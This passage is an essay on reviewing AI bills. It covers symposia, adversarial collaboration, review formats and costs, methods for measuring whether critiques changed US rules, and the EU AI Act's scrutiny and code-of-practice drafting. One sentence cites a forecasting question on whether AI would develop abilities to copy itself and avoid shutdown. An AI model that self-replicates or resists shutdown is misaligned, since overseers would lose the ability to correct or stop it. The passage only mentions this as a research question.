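Scholars often present papers at a law-review symposium before publication, so a critique of other people's proposals can get outside review too. On 13 October 2023, Daniel Ho of Stanford spoke at George Washington University, presenting the article in which Guha and colleagues doubt that several kinds of AI regulation are feasible. The programme, The George Washington Law Review's *Volume 92 Symposium (2023)*, gave the AI panel two hours for four papers. Hadjipanteli (2023), in *Navigating Regulation and Enforcement in the A.I. Era*, reports that each paper got 25 minutes, which left about 20 minutes for questions on all four if the speakers kept to time.

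None of the questions in Hadjipanteli's summary tested the article's arguments about licensing or its other proposals. The moderator asked about litigants' use of AI, and the audience asked about government's use of AI and the organisations of the future. Ho answered the question about government by calling for more technical experts in public service.

The panel included a useful disagreement about applying existing law to new technology. Michael Abramowicz and John Duffy argued that courts should be wary of applying old law to major new technologies, because the people who wrote it couldn't have foreseen them. David Engstrom argued that existing administrative law could adapt to the government's own use of AI, and that this might be better than new legislation. A moderator could have asked all the speakers which existing laws they would trust to handle one particular AI harm. That would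 have brought Ho's doubts about new rules into the argument.

The article appeared in December 2024, 14 months later. It thanks Abramowicz, Engstrom, the moderator and the symposium's attendees for helpful comments, so the event produced some criticism, perhaps informally. A symposium helps by giving authors a deadline and attentive readers, but for a bill with a committee vote in the spring, it is too slow and allows too little time for each text.

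### Asking opponents to agree on a test

Adversarial collaboration is meant to get opponents to do more than exchange objections. The University of Pennsylvania's *Adversarial Collaboration Project* lists three commitments, which it traces to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Each side describes the other's position in terms the other accepts. The two sides design a test that both consider fair, and they agree in advance that the result could change their minds. Then they publish the result together, whichever side it favours.

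One of Kahneman's own disputes was about the word "and". People often judge a combined description, such as a bank teller who is also a feminist, to be more likely than one of its parts, which is a logical error. Ralph Hertwig suspected that some people had read "bank tellers and feminists" as meaning everyone in either group. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers and colleagues, 2001) describes how Hertwig proposed clearer phrases, Kahneman disputed what those phrases would show, and the two tested them with an arbiter's help. Reviewers of a bill could test a disputed phrase in much the same way, by agreeing how many different readings would count as a defect and then giving the phrase to 20 compliance lawyers.

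Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked people who had tried the method whether it was worth the trouble. They contacted 87 scholars and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 projects. Most found it harder than ordinary research, mainly because they had to agree on methods first, but serious conflicts were rare and most thought the results were good. About 34 per cent said their beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. All 29 came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so the survey probably makes the method look easier than it is.

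A trial on AI risk was less encouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of work by 22 people in April and May 2023. Half were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and half were sceptical. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said the arguments hadn't caused the changes in their estimates.

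Each of the two groups could summarise the other's case well, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change both sides' views. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to one of its top questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. The groups also tended to be unsure about different things, so evidence that would settle one group's doubts often wouldn't interest the other.

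For a bill, this suggests asking each side separately what would change its mind, and not expecting the sides to agree on how dangerous AI is. People with very different estimates can still agree on a clause. Ball's critics expected developers to choose lenient certifiers, while he expected the threat of losing protection to prevent this. To test this, a pilot could send the same flawed safety file to every certifier, and each side could write down beforehand how many approvals would prove it wrong. Running the pilot would take longer than most reviews, but agreeing on its design might take an afternoon, and the drafter could write the test into the bill.

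### Comparing the formats

The costs below are rough estimates based on $150 an hour for reviewers and $80 for staff, except the cost of adversarial collaboration, which is the grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for a Forecasting Research Institute project of this kind. Most of the times are also estimates.

| Format | Time | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicited memo | 2 weeks | $2,400 per reviewer | Covers only what interests its author |
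| Open comment | 4–8 weeks | $4,000 to sort 100 comments | Repetition, and silence from people without spare time |
| Line-by-line exchange | 2–3 weeks | $6,000 for two people | Stops without a conclusion, or gets lost in details |
| Law-review symposium | 1 day, then a year or more to publication | $30,000 | Too little time for each paper |
| Closed workshop | 1 day, after a month of planning | $18,000 for 12 people, before travel | Senior people dominate, and outsiders can't see what they said |
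| Delphi rounds | 3–4 weeks | $14,000 for 12 people | Ratings drift together without new reasons |
| Adversarial collaboration | 8 weeks or more | $150,000 | The sides can't find a test that would move them both |

Solicited memos work best for a whole bill, because the organiser can choose the missing expertise and set a deadline. Open comment is a good supplement when the drafter doesn't know who will be affected. Delphi suits questions with numerical answers, such as how many licence applications an agency would receive in its first year. It is less suited to finding an unexpected loophole, since one reviewer may be right about it when all the others are wrong.

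A line-by-line review can be quick, even without the drafter's help. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's proposed federal framework provision by provision and was published 16 days after the framework came out. Such a review produces a useful list of objections, but reviewers have to discuss them with the drafter to learn which ones the drafter can answer.

### Signs that a review is going wrong

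Reviewers may echo whoever spoke first, which the organiser can check by comparing the written critiques with what people say afterwards. Suppose two of six reviewers criticised a clause in writing, a well-known professor opened the meeting by attacking it, and all six now call it the bill's worst fault. If the professor persuaded them, they should be able to give the reason in their own words, privately and in writing. Reviewers also pay attention to what their own side thinks. In the AI-risk trial, one of the questions most likely to change either group's views was whether its peers would change their minds. It helps to start the meeting from the anonymous list and to let the most senior person speak last. A shared document that everyone can read while commenting, like Brundage's, can't provide independent first opinions.

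If reviewers comment only on wording, they may think the structure is already settled, or they may not have understood it. Small changes of wording can matter a great deal, as with the "comparable severity" clause in SB 1047, so the organiser should ask what each comment would change in practice. If no comment would change who has to do what, or what happens when they don't, the panel has reviewed only the drafting. It usually helps to ask reviewers which duty they would delete and what they would put in its place.

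A drafter who answers only friendly points is harder to spot, because the answers may all be good. The organiser should look at everything left unanswered before concluding that this has happened. In Ball's thread, one critic listed five objections, including the one about lenient certifiers, and got no visible reply. But the sympathetic comment about mortgages got none either, so there is little reason to think Ball was avoiding criticism. In a response table, the organiser can count the blanks and refusals for each reviewer. If the drafter accepted most of the supporters' points and left most of the opponents' blank, the organiser should send the table back before publishing it.

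### A six-week review of a 50-page bill

This plan assumes that the organiser has already chosen six reviewers and that they have filled in their disclosures. All figures are estimates. A careful reading at ten minutes a page takes a little over eight hours, and writing the critique takes about as long again.

| Week | Work | Hours per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Reviewers get the frozen text and questions, and write critiques alone | 16 |
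| 3 | Organiser merges the points; reviewers rate them anonymously and give reasons | 2 |
| 4 | Two video meetings on the main disagreements, then final ratings in private | 4 |
| 5 | Drafter revises the bill and fills in the response table | 0 |
| 6 | Reviewers check the new text and the table; organiser publishes both | 4 |

The reviewer who found a problem is the most likely to notice if the revision doesn't fix it, so the last check is worth the four hours it takes.

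| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 6 people × 26 hours × $150 | $23,400 |
| Organiser | 100 hours × $80 | $8,000 |
| Moderator | 15 hours × $150 | $2,250 |
| Lawyer to help redraft clauses | 30 hours × $200 | $6,000 |
| Reserve | 10 per cent | $3,965 |
| Total | | $43,615 |

That is about $7,300 per reviewer, close to the $6,800 per participant that the $150,000 grant would provide for a 22-person project. Fees vary a lot, and a specialist in constitutional law may charge several times the rate assumed here. Week 5 is the most likely to overrun, because the drafter may need to consult a sponsor about any change that affects the political deal behind the bill.

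An organiser with half the money should keep the written critiques and cut the ratings and meetings first. Six reviewers at 20 hours each and 60 hours of the organiser's time would cost $22,800, without a reserve or drafting help. Without meetings, the drafter would have to resolve the reviewers' disagreements alone, so the response table should show where reviewers contradicted each other.

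## Measuring whether a review changed the rule

Few drafters publish a table showing how they answered each critic. Without one, anyone who wants to know whether a review mattered has to compare the drafts and work out why they differ. There are four tests, each harder to pass than the one before:

1. **Changed text.** The wording changed after the critique.
2. **Matched change.** The new wording corresponds to something a reviewer asked for.
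3. **Credited change.** The drafter, or the official record, attributes a matched change to the review.
4. **No likely rival.** A political bargain, industry pressure or a news event probably doesn't explain the change.

A change to a bill during review is weak evidence that the review caused it, because bills change for many reasons. A change that matches a reviewer's request is better evidence, but it may still have had another cause. Virginia's move away from licensing in SB 384, for example, would match a critic's request even if a shortage of money caused it.

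Public credit doesn't always show whether a review caused a change. A sponsor may publicly thank a professor for a change that a lobbyist had already won. A sponsor may also fix a faulty cross-reference that only one reviewer had noticed without acknowledging the review, which almost certainly caused the correction.

### Coding requests and comparing drafts

The coder should list the reviewers' requests before opening the revised draft. Otherwise a vague complaint, such as "the audit section is weak", will seem to match whatever the drafter did to the audit section.

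Each request gets its own row in a table, so a comment that asks for a shorter deadline and a higher fine takes two rows. The row lists the clause, the change wanted, the date, and whether the change would make the law stricter, looser or only clearer. It also lists everyone else who asked for the same thing. Two people then separately compare the drafts and label each request as fully met, partly met, not met or reversed. Finally, they look for credit to the comment in the sponsor's statements, committee reports and any response table.

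How a study counts requests labelled "partly met" can greatly change the success rate it reports. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* compared, on five dimensions, what organised letter-writing campaigns wanted with what the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did. Nineteen per cent matched on all five and 54 per cent on none. The success rate is therefore 19 per cent if only a full match counts, and 46 per cent if any match does.

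Coders also disagree more than one might expect. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters 2011), law students judged whether each change that EPA described in its final rules weakened or strengthened the rule. Agreement between coders was well below 0.75 on some measures and fell to 0.36 for changes that favoured public interest groups, which the researchers attributed partly to how few such changes there were. Anyone coding a bill should publish the level of agreement and have a third person settle disputed classifications.

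A cruder method records only the direction of change. Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, compared the direction in which transport agencies moved, towards more or less regulation, with the direction each commenter wanted. The two matched for 91 of 133 commenters, 68 of whom wanted less regulation. This works reasonably well for comparing groups of commenters, but it gives little information about whether any one request succeeded. For example, someone who wanted a single definition narrowed would count as successful if the agency had dropped a different requirement.

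Text-matching software can handle far more comments. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, looked for phrases of at least ten words that appeared in a comment and in the final rule but not in the proposed one. One of their highest-scoring comments came from Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group. The group asked that limits on banks' own investments also cover those of their top employees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed the rule accordingly.

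The software misses a request that the agency granted in different words. It can also count a phrase that the commenter and the agency both copied from another source, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. They include the preamble in the text they compare, and because the agency explains its decisions there, a quoted comment may score well even if the agency rejected it. Long comments also have an advantage because they contain more phrases to match. For a single bill with about a hundred requests, people should code the requests themselves and use software only to find the differences between drafts.

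### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel makes 100 requests about an AI bill.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests | 100 |
| Matched changes | 30 |
| Matched changes that industry also sought | 20 |
| Matched changes that industry did not seek | 10 |
| Of those 10, credited to the review | 4 |

An organiser who reports that the drafter accepted 30 of the panel's 100 requests overstates the review's influence, because industry might have won 20 of those changes without the panel. The drafter may also already have planned some of the other ten.

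Some of the 30 may not be real concessions. Libgober and Carpenter warn in *Lobbying with Lawyers* (2018) that agencies may write a proposal so that they can later appear to compromise. For example, a drafter who wants companies to report incidents within 30 days could propose 15 days and then agree to 30. Every reviewer who asked for 30 days would have a matched change, even though the drafter had wanted that rule all along.

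To estimate how many matches would have happened anyway, someone who knows the subject can invent 100 plausible requests before the revised draft appears. If 12 of them match the new text, then roughly 12 of the panel's 30 matches might be coincidence. The estimate depends on the quality of the invented requests, which should be about as difficult as the real ones.

Counting only the four credited changes can understate the review's effect. Legislators don't have to say where their ideas came from, so the review may have caused some of the six uncredited changes. It may also have contributed to the 20 that industry wanted. If companies had sought a change for a year and the sponsor agreed a week after an independent engineer explained why it was needed, the engineer probably helped. A sponsor may need both the companies' support and a reason that doesn't come from them.

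Even four may be too high, because a sponsor can give credit out of courtesy. The organiser should publish all the numbers in the table and then investigate the changes that matter most. For each, it helps to find out when the drafter decided, who else had asked by then, and whether the drafter made similar changes to clauses no reviewer had criticised. The last check is especially useful. If the sponsor shortened every deadline in the bill, a reviewer who complained about one of them probably wasn't the reason.

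In these percentages, a corrected comma also counts the same as an abandoned licensing scheme. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, examined US rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters asked only for clearer language, and significantly less often when they asked for substantive changes. A panel could therefore raise its success rate by asking for more clarifications, so the organiser should report the two kinds of request separately.

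### What studies of US agencies have found

Researchers have applied these methods mostly to notice and comment, where the drafts and comments are public. Later researchers cite Golden's 1998 study, an early example, as evidence that businesses are the main participants and that comments often change rules.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), the best-known study of business influence, covered more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence grew with their share of the commenters.

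Wagner and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Industry sent 81 per cent of the comments, and public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. On average, commenters raised 22 significant issues per rule and EPA made changes on 13 of them. About 83 per cent of the changes weakened the rule. EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

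EPA's summaries generally didn't name the companies that commented, so the researchers assumed that industry was behind every weakening change. That is plausible, since rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes. But both this study and Yackee and Yackee's measured change from the proposed rule, and commenters can't weaken a proposal that is already weak. If agencies deliberately propose stricter rules than they want, businesses will seem to win a lot when the final rules are only as weak as the agencies intended.

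Libgober and Carpenter tried to account for exaggerated proposals by studying the share prices of banks that commented on the Federal Reserve's rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. If investors expect the Federal Reserve to retreat from an exaggerated proposal, share prices should already reflect that, so only an unexpected concession should raise them. When the rules came out, shares in banks that had commented outperformed shares in banks that hadn't, by a total of between $3.2 billion and $7 billion.

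This is good evidence that commenting banks gained something, but it doesn't fully establish that their comments were the reason, because the banks with the most to gain from a rule are also the most likely to hire lawyers to comment on it. The method also works only for companies whose shares trade publicly.

Newer studies can distinguish between businesses. Carpenter and colleagues collected 264,709 comments on rules that seven agencies issued under Dodd-Frank, and matched about 53,000 of them to organisations whose wealth they could measure. Wealthier organisations commented more often, and more of their wording appeared in the final rules. Organisations with more members did no better than others. Much of wealthier organisations' advantage seemed to come from technical and legal expertise, which the researchers measured by counting financial terms and legal citations. Campaign donations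 explained little of it.

Not every study finds that wealth helps commenters change a rule. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Rashin, who examined thousands of comments to the SEC and found no apparent link between an organisation's resources and its success in getting changes.

Sending more comments doesn't seem to help much. *Lost in the Flood* (Balla, Beck and colleagues) found that EPA replied to the vast majority of mass comment campaigns, but found little consistency between what the campaigns wanted and what the rules said. *Policy Influence* (Judge-Lord) coded by hand whether coalitions got the outcome they sought, and found little evidence that public pressure campaigns improved their chances. Organisations that run these campaigns usually send technical comments too, so when a campaign appears to succeed, the technical comments may be the reason.

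*Who Gets a Seat at the Table?* (Guseva, Hutton and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about 453 proposed SEC rules. Outcomes were associated with who took part and how sophisticated their comments were, not with the number of comments. Diverse allies may also help. Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist interviewed by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, found that agencies were especially likely to change rules for coalitions of different kinds of organisation. For someone organising a review of an AI bill, six detailed critiques from people with different employers are probably more useful than 6,000 signatures.

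### Academics and companies

Citations seem to overstate academics' influence on rules. Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker (2026), in *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, used a language model to extract about 395,000 positions from more than 65,000 letters on 417 proposed rules. The SEC cited experts, a group that included academics, auditors and lawyers, far more often than their agreement with the final rules would predict. When experts and ordinary investors took opposite sides, both groups did worse than usual and companies did better.

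In *Comments That Count*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced citations and textual changes in the SEC's corporate governance rules and found that public companies' letters were more likely to be followed by both.

An agency has a good reason to cite academic research even if it didn't change the agency's mind, because the citations may help defend a rule in court. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, a court struck down a rule on shareholders' power to nominate directors because the SEC had analysed its costs and benefits inadequately. The SEC then used more academic research, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2021). Duke University's *The Role of Academic Research in SEC Rulemaking* (2021) adds that the SEC cited more papers about the costs of regulation, and that the increase was greatest in proposed rules. The SEC may have learned from this research, but it also knew that a judge might look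 for it.

*SEC Rulemaking* (Pritchard, Guseva and colleagues, 2025) found that academics' comments had no statistically significant effect on whether the SEC adopted a rule, whether anyone challenged it in court or whether it survived. The study covered 84,826 comments but didn't measure changes to the rules' text. An academic's comment could improve a definition without affecting any of those outcomes.

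Part of the problem may be that academics don't know how to participate. The academics Goda and Hahn (2024) surveyed had trouble finding out which issues were open and where their comments would be most useful. Goda and Hahn want agencies to adopt a standard way of citing comments, so that researchers can see how their work shaped a policy. That would make it easier to count the changes agencies credit to comments, but it wouldn't show that the comments caused those changes.

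Academics can also copy successful companies by suggesting specific wording. The highest-scoring comment in Carpenter and colleagues' study came from a law firm acting for the US Chamber of Commerce and others. It included a marked-up copy of the proposed rule, and the SEC adopted several of the edits. The scoring method favours comments that supply wording, but busy drafters favour them too.

### Formal review before publication

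Studies that measure whether scientific peer review changes a regulation are hard to find. The closest evidence concerns OMB's review of important draft rules before agencies issue them. OMB can hold up a rule, so it isn't an outside reviewer, but outsiders can lobby it during the review.

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. They used plagiarism software to compare the drafts from before and after the review, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation. Lobbying was associated with more change. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

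The Center's earlier study found that rules discussed at meetings with outsiders were 29 per cent more likely to change than other rules. Controversial rules probably lead to more meetings and change more often, so the meetings may not have caused the difference.

These results can't be used to judge peer review, because a panel of scientists doesn't have OMB's power or receive visitors as OMB does. A researcher could test peer review properly by taking the published peer reviews of the most influential scientific assessments, coding the reviewers' requests, and checking whether each request changed the revised assessment or the rule that relied on it. The researcher would need to count changes to the assessment and the rule separately, because an agency can correct its science without changing its policy.

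### Influence that a comparison of drafts misses

If critics persuade a drafter to abandon a proposal, there is no final text to compare with the draft. Downing and colleagues found that ordinary investors' views were about 7 percentage points more likely than average to match the outcome when the SEC dropped a provision, but slightly less likely than average when it adopted one. Someone who studied only adopted rules would conclude that these investors had almost no influence. Rewriting a provision can be legally risky, so an agency facing strong objections may find it easier to drop the provision.

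Critics can also change a rule before the agency publishes a proposal. For the rules that Wagner and colleagues studied, EPA recorded an average of 178 contacts with outside groups before it published each proposal. Industry averaged 84 informal contacts per rule, and public interest groups averaged 0.7. Any changes industry won in those conversations were already in the proposal, so comparing the proposal with the final rule can't detect them.

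Yackee surveyed people who had commented on 19 transport rules at this early stage. Almost 40 per cent of respondents had also talked privately with officials. After allowing for involvement by Congress and OMB, she estimated that private contact raised a participant's chance of getting the direction of change they wanted from 58 to 82 per cent. Seven of the 19 rules never took effect, and private contact seemed to matter for those too, although the sample was small. Someone who circulates an AI bill privately should therefore keep a dated copy from before the first outsider read it.

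Other effects appear after the review ends. About 70 per cent of the 90 EPA rules changed again after they became final. Those rules averaged five revisions, and most of the revisions were made without another comment period. A request left out of the final rule could have been adopted two years later. For an AI law, the coder should check again after the first amendments and the first set of agency rules.

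A reviewer's argument can also reappear in a different law. The coder can search later bills for distinctive definitions from the critique, but needs to check for a common source. When legislators copy from an earlier bill, as they did from SB 53, one successful edit can appear in several laws even though the reviewer persuaded only one drafter.

Drafters can also credit a review with a change they had already decided to make. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of EPA, compared notice and comment to Japanese Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that happens elsewhere. In his account, EPA learned what it needed from informal meetings and by floating ideas in speeches or leaking them to the trade press. A sponsor who has privately agreed to drop a clause can likewise wait for a professor to criticise it and then announce that the experts were persuasive. This would count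 as a credited change, and only a dated record of the earlier decision would show that the review had not caused it.

### From agencies to legislatures

Wagner (2025) later studied the full life cycle of rules and concluded that public deliberation influences them, but agencies differ substantially in how they engage with it. Results from one agency may therefore be a poor guide to another, and a worse guide to a legislature. Most of the studies also cover pollution, transport or finance, where companies and agencies have dealt with each other for decades.

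The rates of change are the least transferable part of this evidence when applied to bills instead of regulations. Courts may reject a final rule that goes too far beyond the proposal, so agencies have a reason to make small changes and to prefer deletions to additions. A legislature can replace an entire bill in one afternoon. It also doesn't have to answer comments, so a low number of credited changes means much less for a bill than for a regulation.

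Business may not dominate legislation in the same way either. The Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) describes research finding that policy historians often credit significant policy changes to advocacy groups that claim to represent the public, even though businesses and trade associations are much more numerous. This is consistent with the agency studies, because historians write about major reforms while most rulemaking studies count amendments to details. Historians may also prefer writing about campaigners to writing about trade associations.

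In both agencies and legislatures, politicians can also cause a change that seems to come from a review. Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), a study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that attention from Congress limited interest groups' influence over agencies. In a legislature, politicians decide the wording themselves, so a vote count or a deal between sponsors will often explain a change better than any comment does.

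The warnings about method also apply to bills. Like an agency, a sponsor can pad a bill with demands it expects to give up, and can meet companies before publishing anything. Legislatures keep no equivalent of EPA's list of contacts, so the coder has to reconstruct events from dated amendments, committee analyses, letters and interviews. Interviewing a legislator who opposed the change, as well as the sponsor who made it, is useful because the opponent has less reason to give the reviewers undeserved credit.

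## How Europe reviewed the AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Critics inside and outside the EU's institutions have examined it since 2020. The EU has published enough of its exchanges with them for an outsider to trace how several of their requests became law.

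The European Commission began with a white paper in February 2020 and took comments until mid-June. It received 1,215 replies, according to its *Impact Assessment* (2021), including 406 from citizens, 352 from business, 160 from civil society and 152 from academic institutions. About 42 per cent of respondents favoured a new AI law, 33 per cent preferred to adapt existing laws, and 3 per cent thought existing law was enough.

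Many of the more specific complaints concerned the white paper's definition of high risk. An application would count as high risk only if it was in a risky sector, such as health care, and its use was also risky. Of 408 stakeholders who sent position papers, 74 said the definition was unclear or needed improvement. Some wanted more than two levels of risk, and at least five business associations and large companies objected to sorting AI by sector.

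### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's two opinions

Before the European Commission proposes a major law, its staff write an impact assessment and send it to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. The Board judges the assessment's quality but, as the Commission explains, has no say over policy objectives. A proposal normally can't go ahead after a negative opinion. Staff can revise and resubmit the assessment, but after a second negative opinion only a Commission vice-president can put the proposal to the commissioners.

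The Board is only partly independent. Pircher (2023), in *The EU's Commission Regulatory Scrutiny Board*, reports that it has had nine members since January 2023, of whom five, including the chair, come from the Commission and four are recruited from outside. It can also hold up a proposal, which makes it more like OMB's review of American rules than a panel of outside critics.

Staff submitted the AI Act's impact assessment in November 2020, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected it a month later. The Board complained mainly that the assessment didn't explain what each policy option contained, how the Act would fit with planned liability rules, or whether its costs would keep small firms out of the market (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2021). It also made a longer list of requests, and staff responded to each point in an annex to the final assessment.

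| What the Board wanted | What staff said they had done |
|---|---|
| The content of each option, including rejected ones | Added a table of chosen and discarded alternatives |
| A firm basis for the four banned practices | Explained each ban and considered others, including a complete ban on remote biometric identification |
| A reliable way to identify high-risk systems | Set out criteria based on the severity and likelihood of harm, and applied them to a pool that included 132 uses collected by the standards body ISO |
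| A reason to think that a changing high-risk list was compatible with legal certainty | Promised legal limits on changes, with an impact assessment, consultation and a transition period each time |
| A fairer account of what different stakeholders thought | Broke down the consultation results by group on several issues |
| A definition of success | Defined it as no violations of safety or fundamental rights, and rapid uptake of AI |

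This is the closest thing to a response table in the Act's history. The original quotes the Board's comments, and the Board checked the revised assessment.

In March 2021 the Board gave a positive opinion, noting "substantial changes and significant improvements", but it still couldn't tell where the cost figures came from. Staff had estimated that complying with the main requirements would cost a business €6,000 to €7,000 per application at first, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The Board wanted to know why these figures differed from those in the study the Commission had ordered. Staff then added an explanation, but the Board had already cleared the proposal and didn't give a third opinion. Its doubts were reasonable, since Yew and colleagues cite a far higher figure of €400,000 for some systems, although the two estimates may not count the same things.

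Most of the answers in the annex describe improvements to how the Act is explained rather than to the Act itself. The promise about future changes to the high-risk list is more substantial, but staff may have planned it all along. The Commission didn't publish the November draft alongside the final assessment, so readers can't compare them.

The high-risk definition changed between the white paper and the proposal of April 2021. The Commission dropped the sector test and instead listed particular uses, such as scoring people for credit. Some respondents to the consultation had asked for this, but the Board had also demanded a clearer basis for the list, so the change cannot be attributed solely to either.

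### Whether a negative opinion changes a proposal

First rejections were fairly common at the time. Holdorf (2021), in *Regulatory Scrutiny Board raises Better Regulation concerns*, reports that the Board initially rejected 46 per cent of the impact assessments it saw in 2020, and he blames political deadlines. FleishmanHillard, the consultancy that published his article, adds that assessments improved on average after a negative opinion. However, staff can make an assessment more thorough without changing the proposed law.

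In a broader study, Senninger and Blom-Hansen (2021) analysed 673 of the Board's opinions with text-analysis software and compared almost 100 draft proposals with the final versions. They concluded that the Board is an active watchdog and that the Commission's departments take it seriously. Comparing drafts is the right method, but the finding covers all kinds of opinion and doesn't establish how much a negative one changes the substance of a law.

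A study that isolates that effect is hard to find. It would be hard to do because the Board gives negative opinions to the worst-prepared proposals, which would probably change more even without a negative opinion. A researcher could compare proposals that narrowly failed with ones that narrowly passed.

Pircher is more critical of the Board. She argues that it works in private and may favour business, and she wants to abolish its effective veto. Her study relies on published documents, seven interviews and a few selected cases, such as the EU's law on companies' duties over human rights and the environment. An Austrian workers' organisation and LobbyControl, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, commissioned the study. Its evidence justifies taking the concern seriously but doesn't show a general bias towards business.

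A 2022 essay in Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, gives a plausible reason for such a bias. A reviewer who demands predictable, quantified effects will tend to favour the status quo, especially when a law is the first of its kind. The AI Act's figures fit this description, since the costs are in euros while the table of benefits lists reduced risks to safety and rights as "not quantifiable".

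The Board approved the Act despite that table, and several of its requests would have helped people who wanted stricter rules. It asked staff to justify their choice of bans, consider alternatives and report minority views. The Act is therefore weak evidence that the Board obstructs regulation.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board could still be strict in 2026. It gave a second negative opinion to the assessment for a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. Staff submitted another version on 30 April, and the Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) let them proceed, so the apparent veto only caused a delay.

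### What critics of the 2021 proposal got

The Commission's proposal gave outsiders specific clauses to criticise. The EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), published a formal opinion within two months, and two academic critiques soon followed.

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) thought it made sense to have different rules for different levels of risk, but they doubted that some of the provisions would achieve anything and worried about enforcement. They also objected to maximum harmonisation, in which an EU law stops member states from adopting stricter rules on the same matter, much like preemption in American law.

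*How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by members of a law and technology group at the University of Birmingham, found that the proposal did not adequately protect fundamental rights, the rule of law or democracy. One of its main criticisms was that the proposal gave no rights to people harmed by an AI system.

The table follows four requests into the Act that the EU adopted in June 2024.

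| Request | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let affected people complain (both academic critiques) | No complaint procedure | Anyone can complain to the national authority; some people can ask for an explanation of a decision | Partly met |
| Make the ban on manipulative AI usable (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius) | Covered hidden techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour | Also covers deception, and techniques that have that effect whatever the aim | Partly met |
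| Leave room for stricter national laws (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius) | Little room | Exceptions for workers' protection and remote biometric identification | Mostly not met |
| Ban automated recognition of people in public places (EDPB and EDPS) | Banned live identification by police, with exceptions | Keeps a ban with exceptions | Not met |

The Act requires the national authority to take a complaint into account but doesn't guarantee the person who complains a remedy. The ban on manipulation now covers only "significant" harm. Someone coding these requests could reasonably record both as successes or both as disappointments.

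EDPB and EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) had more success on social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character. It called for a ban on every kind of social scoring. The proposal banned it only for public authorities, and the 2024 Act extends the ban to companies.

None of this proves that the critics caused the changes. The complaint procedure counts as a matched change under the four tests of influence, but the Act doesn't credit any scholar for it. Consumer groups, civil liberties groups and members of the European Parliament wanted it too. They may have got the idea from the academic critiques, or the academics may have written down what many people already thought.

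The release of ChatGPT is an even more obvious rival explanation for the rules on general-purpose models. Edwards (2022), in *Regulating AI in Europe*, argued that the proposal treated AI as a finished product with one maker, although several companies may build and adapt a system in turn. She wanted duties for those at the start of the chain, including providers of general-purpose AI. The final Act has such duties, but OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months after her paper, and by 2023 legislators would have paid attention to general-purpose models without her prompting.

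Requests that fitted within the Commission's structure seem to have done better than requests to change it. Parliament and the Council could add a complaint procedure or widen a ban without changing the basic design, which borrows heavily from product safety law. Four requests are too few to prove the pattern, but the critics' later views are consistent with it. In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung, two of the Birmingham critics, still find "good reasons for skepticism" about the adopted law's architecture. To influence the architecture, they would have needed to persuade the Commission before April 2021.

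### Outsiders write the code of practice

The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, by default those trained with more than 10^25 operations, to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but gives little detail about how. The Commission's AI Office therefore organised the drafting of a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply.

In this process the independent experts were the drafters. The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics and researchers, to write the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist, and two people whose views on regulation have already come up, Markus Anderljung and Rishi Bommasani. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere commented on the drafts. They worked in four groups:

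- transparency and copyright
- identifying and assessing systemic risks
- technical measures to reduce those risks
- governance within companies

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025. The Act's deadline was 2 May. Developers had about three weeks to study the final text before their duties began on 2 August.

Two provisions changed a good deal along the way.

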